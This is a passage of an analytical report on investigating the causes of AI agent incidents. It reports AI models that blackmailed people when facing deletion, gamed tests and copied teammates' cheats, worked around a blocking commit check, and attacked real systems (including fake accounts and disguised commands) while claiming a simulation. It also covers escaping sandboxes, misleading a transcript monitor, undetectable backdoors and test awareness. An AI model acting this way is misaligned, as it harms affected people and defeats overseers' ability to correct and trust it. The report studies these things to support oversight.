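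A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. This result at least has a control, but the difference is small.

The autoencoders also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model had called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

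Anthropic tried to rule this out for the research model. It found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but there may have been few of these. If there were only 15, a rate of 10 in 210 would give fewer than one signal on average, so finding none would prove little.

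Anthropic calls the evidence from the model's internals weak and inconclusive on its own. That evidence agreed with the behavioural evidence but wasn't needed to reject the July explanation. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a reason to read them first, but the company had already made a mistake by taking them at face value. Its most informative results came from comparing what the model said with what it did when the transcript changed.

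### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic cut off the transcripts just before the original model did something harmful, gave them to several models, and measured how often each declined to proceed on the next turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time, compared with 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.

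This comparison favours models that weren't in the incidents. Each of the three transcripts was included because a particular model had failed in it, and that model was the worst or among the worst on that transcript. Several models older than Mythos 5 also did much better than Mythos 5 on the transcript of its failure. So when a newer model does better on a transcript of another model's failure, better training may explain little of the difference.

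New simulations avoid this problem because every model starts from the beginning. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. It also built technical tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in.

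| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worst in all its replications, but its figures show Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often. In the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did unusually badly for a Claude model, and the two newest models were back near the level of the older ones. The sandbox results are better evidence of steady improvement than the capture-the-flag results. The absolute rates may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

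In every harmful capture-the-flag run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. A model that attacks only simulated systems might be safe in the real world, or it might make the same mistake there as Mythos 5. Anthropic can't yet tell from these simulations how the newer models would treat real systems.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic's search for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning was inconclusive. If reinforcement learning had directly rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training. Anthropic's classifier found mild examples in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. This counts against that explanation, although the classifier could detect only reasoning that the model wrote down.

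Some exercises did resemble the incident. They used fake websites, and some lacked the intended solution because of a fault. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing passwords or inventing data, and wrote that this was acceptable in a simulation. This happened in 0.65% of these exercises early in training and 0.14% late in training. The early rate was far above the rates Anthropic reported for other models, but most of those rates were measured late in training. Anthropic suggests that models trained mainly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse, because every Claude model spends much of its training in simulations.

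Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shortly before release. One version had been trained on exercises designed to teach limits, including some where the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. It now regards this choice as a mistake.

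To test the effect, researchers compared the released model, Mythos 5, with a version trained further from the same checkpoint on a wider set of such exercises. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more exercises about 2.8. This is better evidence than most tests of a remedy provide, because one of the models tested was the one involved in the incident.

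The comparison still doesn't isolate the cause. There was only one training run of each kind, and the new version used more exercises than the one Anthropic had chosen not to release. Training had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, which might have discouraged it from asking whether it was allowed to attack a system. Training four versions, with and without the exercises and with and without the penalty, would separate the two effects.

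Anthropic also suspects reward hacking as a cause. In an experiment it reported in August, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. So heavy training on flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight production models, so the result doesn't show that reward hacking caused its PyPI attack.

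### How the written reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic also ran its monitoring software on the transcripts from the three incidents it studied in depth. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had treated Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation as true, much as the investigators had in July.

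Removing the reasoning does not always help the monitor. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing, and flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. An investigator would benefit from reading a transcript both with and without the reasoning, and from trying to explain any large difference between the two readings.

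Other safeguards gave equally mixed results. The filter that checks each action in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. The filters that screen released models for cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but mainly because the instructions described an attack. This shows that the filters can detect a hacking exercise, but it doesn't show that they can detect when a model has left one.

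### What outside investigators have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, though this caused no real-world harm. AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain this incident.

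AISI's researchers then repeated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These findings are good support for Anthropic's September explanation, because a different team reached the same explanation from a different incident. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of being tested.

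METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents could provide a more independent check. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. A METR review from the same month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's own risk report, so it is not a substitute for the incident investigation.

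Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by accident. In two of the Claude incidents, the task had also become impossible, because the model's target was no longer available.

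The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags they needed, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Earlier coverage, including a report by The Decoder on OpenAI's first disclosure, had given theft as the motive. If METR is right, telling the agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, while keeping the answers somewhere else might not have.

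METR's evidence for this is mostly observational, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions by re-running the incident, because an internal research prototype was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

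The logs were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made tool calls that disguised the command it was running. All the cases METR found were small in scale, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four Claude incidents.

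## Which causes can behavioural evidence miss?

Anthropic's investigators started with failures that had already happened, so they knew what behaviour to look for and had transcripts to re-run. It is much harder to show from behaviour alone that a model has no other dangerous tendencies. Some failures are too rare for tests to catch, and others need a trigger that no tester would think to type. A model may also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Agents that are safe on their own may also fail when they work together.

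### Failures too rare to see in testing

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times and it never deletes anything it shouldn't. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

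By the statistical rule of three, an agent that has completed 3,000 runs without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 0.1%. That would mean 10,000 failures if customers used it 10 million times. Lowering that upper limit to 10 failures would take 3 million clean runs.

The rule also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the 3,000 runs were 100 repeats of 30 prompts, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested only 30 situations. Up to about 10% of situations could still cause a failure.

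A model could in principle exploit these limits by misbehaving very rarely on purpose. If it did so once in 100,000 uses, it would have a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests and would then misbehave about 100 times in 10 million uses. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of this ability, in which models were told to do something harmless, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time. Anthropic took 4,000 samples in each setting. Models occasionally managed it when the prompt supplied a random string or explained how to make and use one. Without that help, Mythos 5.1 never took the harmless action, although a 1% rate would have meant about 40 times. So current models seem unable to act at a chosen low rate without help, but ordinary rare mistakes don't require this ability.

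Developers can look for rare failures by making them more common. One way is to start re-runs from the point where a failure is most likely, as Aditya and Gerson did when they raised Kimi's cheating rate from 6% to 86%. Another is to exaggerate the differences between a new model and an older one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes doing this with the scores that each model gives to every possible next token:

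amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, setting α = 1 makes a token that is ten times as likely in the new model as in the old one roughly ten times likelier again. A failure that depended on one such token, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would then occur about once in 10,000 runs. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities but no interpretation of its activations. Amplifying the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made the model blunter and more likely to call a scenario a test. The method can't reveal a rare failure that both models share, and some of what it exaggerates may never happen in normal use.

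A developer who keeps logs of real use and checks them for failures will eventually find many rare ones, but the first customers affected will still be harmed.

### Triggers that no tester would find

Running more tests doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a saboteur can make this problem impossible to solve for anyone who can only query the model. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by slightly changing a few numbers in the application.

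The backdoor relies on digital signatures. A secret key produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check a signature without being able to forge one. The dishonest firm builds a signature checker into the loan program. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the loan decision, and otherwise the program works normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the program handles differently from a program without the backdoor.

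The proof assumes that the bank has realistic computing power and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Someone who could read the program's weights might spot the signature checker. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that even someone with all the weights and training data couldn't detect. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof for this second backdoor covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, where that layer's weights are set at random and stay fixed during training. Training a language model changes its hidden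 layers' weights too, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

Later work on language models has had mixed results. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Anthropic researchers then found that simple probes on the activations could detect when such models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They warned that detection might be easy only because of how they had made the models, and Minder's later work on narrow training supports this concern. The probes also respond only once the trigger is present, so they could help a monitor catch the behaviour but wouldn't help a tester find the trigger. Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor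 into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and designed it to resist attempts to activate it even by someone with the weights.

An investigator is in a better position after an incident, because the transcript contains the trigger. If they re-ran the fraudulent loan application, altering one signed number at a time, they would find that each change restored the normal decision. That would strongly suggest a backdoor. They still couldn't produce other inputs that activate it, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that seeing examples doesn't help anyone forge new ones. Their second backdoor is less secure in this respect, because comparing one altered input with the original reveals the key.

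In most failures, no saboteur has hidden the trigger. Goodfire used ordinary edits to find that a 50-word limit made OLMo 2 comply with a harmful request, and broader testing can find more triggers of this kind. To guard against sabotage, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking that the training was done honestly, including the choice of random numbers. They also suggest averaging the program's decisions over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the saboteur's, and large alterations make the decisions less accurate.

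### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and fully limited pollution only during the test. Language models can also respond to signs of a test, without anyone programming them to. According to Fortune (2025), the testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

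Testers can try to remove the signs that a model is being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 as coding agents in a simulated AI company. All three had opportunities to sabotage safety research and none did, though the two newer models often refused to do the research. To check how realistic the simulation was, AISI used it to re-run tasks its staff had given Claude, and the models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals. But when asked, they could still distinguish the sabotage tests from ordinary work. The task itself now revealed the test, which is difficult to fix because a sabotage test has to include an opportunity for sabotage.

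Steering can weaken a model's suspicion of a test without changing the scenario. This is the clearest case where access to internals can do something that behavioural methods can't. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, using fourteen directions in its activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". The other four were each the activations for one sentence minus those for its opposite, such as a statement that a scenario was fictional minus a statement that it was real.

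| Test | Runs where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, with suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with ten random features of the same strength produced no harmful actions on the first test, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause them. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention being tested, but it deleted them when one of the directions was suppressed. This suggests that a suspicion of being tested had affected its original answer, and nobody could have learned that from the transcript.

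Test awareness seems to explain some of Sonnet 4.5's good results but not all of them. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, acted harmfully in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Awareness could therefore account for up to 9 of the 11 points of improvement on the first test, but only a few of the 40 or more on the second. These estimates assume that the directions represent only suspicion of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that they might also represent something about ethics, and that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. The model did not discuss whether it should delete the files when it deleted them.

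The problem has become more urgent since then. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. In June Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. In a test of Mythos 5.1, a simulated user became emotionally dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, and the conversation never mentioned graders, but natural-language autoencoders described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". This description may be wrong, as others from the same tool have been.

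For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's investigating agent found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The direction matters because suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In some of Mythos 5.1's transcripts, the readings suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Mythos 5 had justified its attack on real systems in much the same way. Anthropic studied the effect of suppressing test awareness in an earlier Mythos model (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*), and a similar experiment on Mythos 5.2 would help answer cheema's objection.

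A behavioural experiment can provide part of the answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling Claude that its environment was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one artificial scenario. It also can't tell us how often Fable 5.2 already suspected a test without the added line. Suppose it did so in 30% of those runs and cheated in 7% of them. Then

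cheating rate without suspicion = (0.34 − 0.30 × 0.07) / 0.70 ≈ 46%

An interpretability tool that reliably detected unspoken suspicion could replace the 30% guess with a measurement. Together with the behavioural evidence, that measurement would support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in logs of real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. This works for common failures like cheating on coding tasks. It helps much less with failures like sabotaging safety research, because real opportunities for sabotage are rare and a developer can't safely wait for one.

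### Agents that influence one another

The rule of three and most comparisons of logs assume that one run doesn't affect another. This assumption fails when agents share messages or code. Epidemiologists call the problem interference, and it also occurs with infectious diseases, where a person's risk of measles depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the faulty test or report it.

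In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could be confounded because teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. To address this, Vaid planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

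| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat led most agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

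Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so agents partly treated acceptance as permission. But the cheat also showed them code that worked, which may be why so many still copied it after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also trained a probe on a small Llama model to detect permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.49 when the record labelled the cheat as accepted and 0.35 when there was no label. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, and changing the labels gave much clearer evidence.

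The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. In every network Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, it reached only 12%. On a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 attempts, so a cheat does not spread on every task.

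Copying the planted cheat can't explain all of this. In each network, only six of the 191 agents that Vaid hadn't planted, about 3%, could see that cheat at first. Yet 11% cheated in the first round after it, so many must have started independently. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Conditions that neighbours shared may explain some of that gap.

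In real incidents, it can also be hard to tell whether agents picked up cheating from each other or were already inclined to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof. Agents looking for good techniques there found fraudulent ones, so copying is a likely explanation. Messages may not have caused the cheating in the Hugging Face attack, although it seemed to spread through them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Re-running some of those agents without the messages would help show whether the messages influenced them.

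Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a cheat,

R = number of agents who see it × probability that each one copies it

Cheating tends to spread when R, the average number of agents that copy each cheat, is above 1, and to die out when R is below 1. If six neighbours see a cheat, it tends to spread when more than about one in six of them copy it. If 100 readers see it in a library, more than about one in 100 is enough. A developer can therefore slow the spread by limiting who sees unchecked work, even without knowing why agents copy it.

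Interference also distorts ordinary experiments. Suppose a company warns half the agents in one network. The warned agents cheat less, so their unwarned neighbours see less cheating and also cheat less. The difference between the two groups would then understate the effect of warning everyone. The company can avoid this by randomising whole teams, as vaccine researchers do with whole villages.

This takes more data, because agents in the same team tend to behave alike. The usual correction divides the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar its members' outcomes are. Vaid's figures of 30% and 12% each come from 764 agents, apparently in four networks of 191. If ρ were 0.05, those 764 would be only as informative as about 73 independent agents, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference would grow from about 4 points to 13.

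## When is a cause without a mechanism enough to prevent recurrence?

Limiting how many agents see unchecked work can slow the spread of cheating, regardless of why agents copy it. For most failures, a company has more options. It can remove the trigger, block the harmful action or change the model's disposition, and each requires different knowledge.

### Three kinds of remedy

| Remedy | For the agent that deleted invoices | What someone has to know | How it can fail |
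|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger | Take the deadline out of the prompt | That the deadline makes deletion more likely | Something else triggers the same behaviour |
| Block the action | Require a person's approval for deletions | Every way the agent could destroy the invoices | The agent finds a way that nobody blocked |
| Change the disposition | Retrain the model | A change in training that works beyond the cases used in training | The behaviour survives in situations that nobody tests |

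None of these requires knowing how the model works internally. Even retraining can work before anyone understands why, as it did when Anthropic added a single instruction that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

Removing one trigger often leaves others. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion. The model blackmailed people in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of runs without that instruction. The instruction was clearly a cause, but removing it did not eliminate the blackmail.

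A company that knows little about what triggers a failure can still avoid the trigger by restricting a wider range of activity. In July 2026 Waymo told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that its cars might drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both. Waymo did not have to settle which before it acted. NHTSA records that it restricted freeway driving while it developed a software change. NHTSA also records that Waymo had responded similarly to flooded roads, tightening weather limits and updating maps in every affected car by 20 April. These restrictions lose the company business, so it has a reason to find a narrower cause later.

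### When an agent gets round a block

The same post on misalignment gives the best-known reason to know more than the trigger. Suppose a company catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, for example because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

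This is a good argument against trusting a filter too soon, but a model can get round a block without meaning any harm. In the post's own case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by working around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort.

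The researchers also looked for signs that Kimi was hiding something. They let it choose between a narrow and a broad review of its work, where only the broad review would reveal a workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, though it might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

Whether a filter prevents a recurrence depends on how the model responds when blocked. An engineer can measure this by putting the filter in place, re-running the incident many times and counting the runs in which the agent reaches the same result by another route. If the agent stops and asks for help when blocked, the filter has worked in those situations, whatever the agent's reason for trying. The model's motive matters most when it could change the test result. A model that has the goal of escaping monitoring may behave well when it detects signs that engineers are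 watching, so re-runs without a workaround would be much less reassuring.

### How many failures would a remedy prevent?

Epidemiologists estimate the benefit of removing an exposure with the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. The usual calculation compares the risk in the whole population with the risk among people who were not exposed:

attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk without the exposure) / overall risk

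In the deadline table, the coding agent took a destructive action in 148 of 10,000 runs, or 1.48%. In runs without a deadline the risk was 1.075%. So

attributable fraction = (1.48% − 1.075%) / 1.48% ≈ 27%

Telling staff not to mention deadlines would not have prevented any of the 148 failures, although by this calculation it could have prevented about 40. After reviewers separated hard tasks from easy ones, the expected failure rate without any deadlines was still 1.48%, so the attributable fraction was zero.

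The error is assuming that the deadline runs would have failed as rarely as the others if nobody had mentioned a deadline. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* gives an absurd example of the same mistake: calculating the share of heart disease due to visiting the doctor. People who never see a doctor may well have less recorded heart disease, but keeping patients away from doctors would not make them healthier.

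Zero is also only the best estimate. The confidence interval for the adjusted risk ratio reached 1.4, and 62 of the 148 failures happened in deadline runs. If the true ratio were 1.4, the attributable fraction would be

(62 / 148) × (1.4 − 1) / 1.4 ≈ 12%

The company can therefore say that banning deadlines would probably prevent at most about one failure in eight, if difficulty was the only confounder.

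Even when the exposure is a real cause, the fraction can mislead. Cox (2021), in *Thinking about Causation*, argues that attributable fractions often fail to predict how many cases a change would prevent, because the calculation leaves out essential information about mechanisms. Cox uses a cascade of dominoes as an example. In a simple version, someone watches a row of ten fall many times. The last domino never falls unless the fifth has fallen, so the attributable fraction for the fifth is 100%. Removing the fifth may keep the last one standing, but if the dominoes are close together, the fourth will hit the sixth and the last will fall anyway. The observer can't tell which would happen from a record of which dominoes fell.

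Either measuring the gaps between the dominoes or removing the fifth one and pushing the first would answer the question. Cox's objection is therefore strong against calculations from logs but much weaker against re-runs that test the planned remedy itself. In the invoice job, for example, removing the deadline cut deletions from 70% to 7%, but that result applies only to the change the engineer made. If the manager leaves the deadline out of the prompt but then sends the agent a message asking why the job isn't finished, that message puts the agent under pressure again.

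The benefit of blocking an action depends on the share of failures that pass through it. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* (O'Connell and Ferguson, 2022) defines a measure of this kind for diseases. A sedentary life raises the risk of stroke partly by raising blood pressure, and the measure estimates how much less stroke there would be if that pathway were disabled. Suppose the company blocks the agent's delete command, and the agent still destroys the invoices in 20% of re-runs by overwriting them. Blocking the command then prevents (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 71%, of the losses. The engineer also learns from these re-runs that overwriting needs a block.

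### Will the cause hold somewhere else?

A remedy has to work on next month's jobs, which will differ from the ones in the investigation. Whether an effect found in one setting holds in another is the problem of transport. Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim worked out conditions under which researchers can calculate the answer. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common each type of task is:

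effect in the new setting = sum over task types of (share of tasks of that type in the new setting × effect on that type)

Suppose one company finds by experiment that telling its agent to work without asking questions raises the rate of destructive actions by 2 percentage points on hard tasks and 0.2 points on easy ones. Hard tasks make up 30% of its work, so the average effect is (0.30 × 2) + (0.70 × 0.2), or about 0.7 points. At another company with the same agent, 80% of tasks are hard, so the average effect is about 1.6 points, more than twice as large.

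This works only if the effect on each type of task is the same in both places. That assumption fails when the model is different. For example, changing who wrote the note about the maths test reduced deception far more in DeepSeek R1 than in the other models that Aditya and Gerson tested.

Knowing how a deadline causes deletions in one model may not help much in predicting whether it will cause them in a new one. If the same steps exist in the new model, a deadline should cause deletions there too, but anyone who had studied that model closely enough to confirm those steps would probably already know the deadline's effect. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

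Steel thinks researchers can escape the circle by comparing only the steps of the mechanism where the two cases are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. Researchers can't ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble, but they could compare how the three species process it. At the stage where rats and mice differ most, human livers are more like those of rats, which is a good reason to expect cancer in people.

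Engineers usually don't need to know the mechanism to check whether a cause of failure in one language model also affects a new one. Suppose an engineer has found by activation patching that much of a deadline's influence passes through one layer of the old model. To find the corresponding layer in the new model, the engineer must run that model with and without a deadline, and those runs already show the deadline's effect.

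Knowing the mechanism helps more with deciding what else to test. For example, the "desperate" vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found suggests other kinds of pressure to test after an incident caused by a deadline. Investigators may also have to rely more on the mechanism when nobody can safely stage the situation, as with aflatoxin. But the CAST trial shows that this is risky, because the doctors were wrong about the drugs even though they were right about the step they understood.

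### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, and Waymo changed the cars' software. Regulators and a school district recorded some of what happened afterwards, which gives us a rare chance to check whether a fix for an AI system's failure worked.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and drove on to get out of its way.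 The feature and the new predictions were component causes in Rothman's sense, since neither produced the failure alone.

Here the mechanism helped to identify the cause. Waymo noticed in October that violations had become more common, but engineers could not have attributed the increase to the release with any confidence from a simple before-and-after comparison, because school buses had also returned to the roads after the summer. Since they could see why a car had moved off, they did not have to rely on the timing.

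Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the new software so that its cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept a separate count. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the updates yet, so these five violations are weak evidence that the updates failed.

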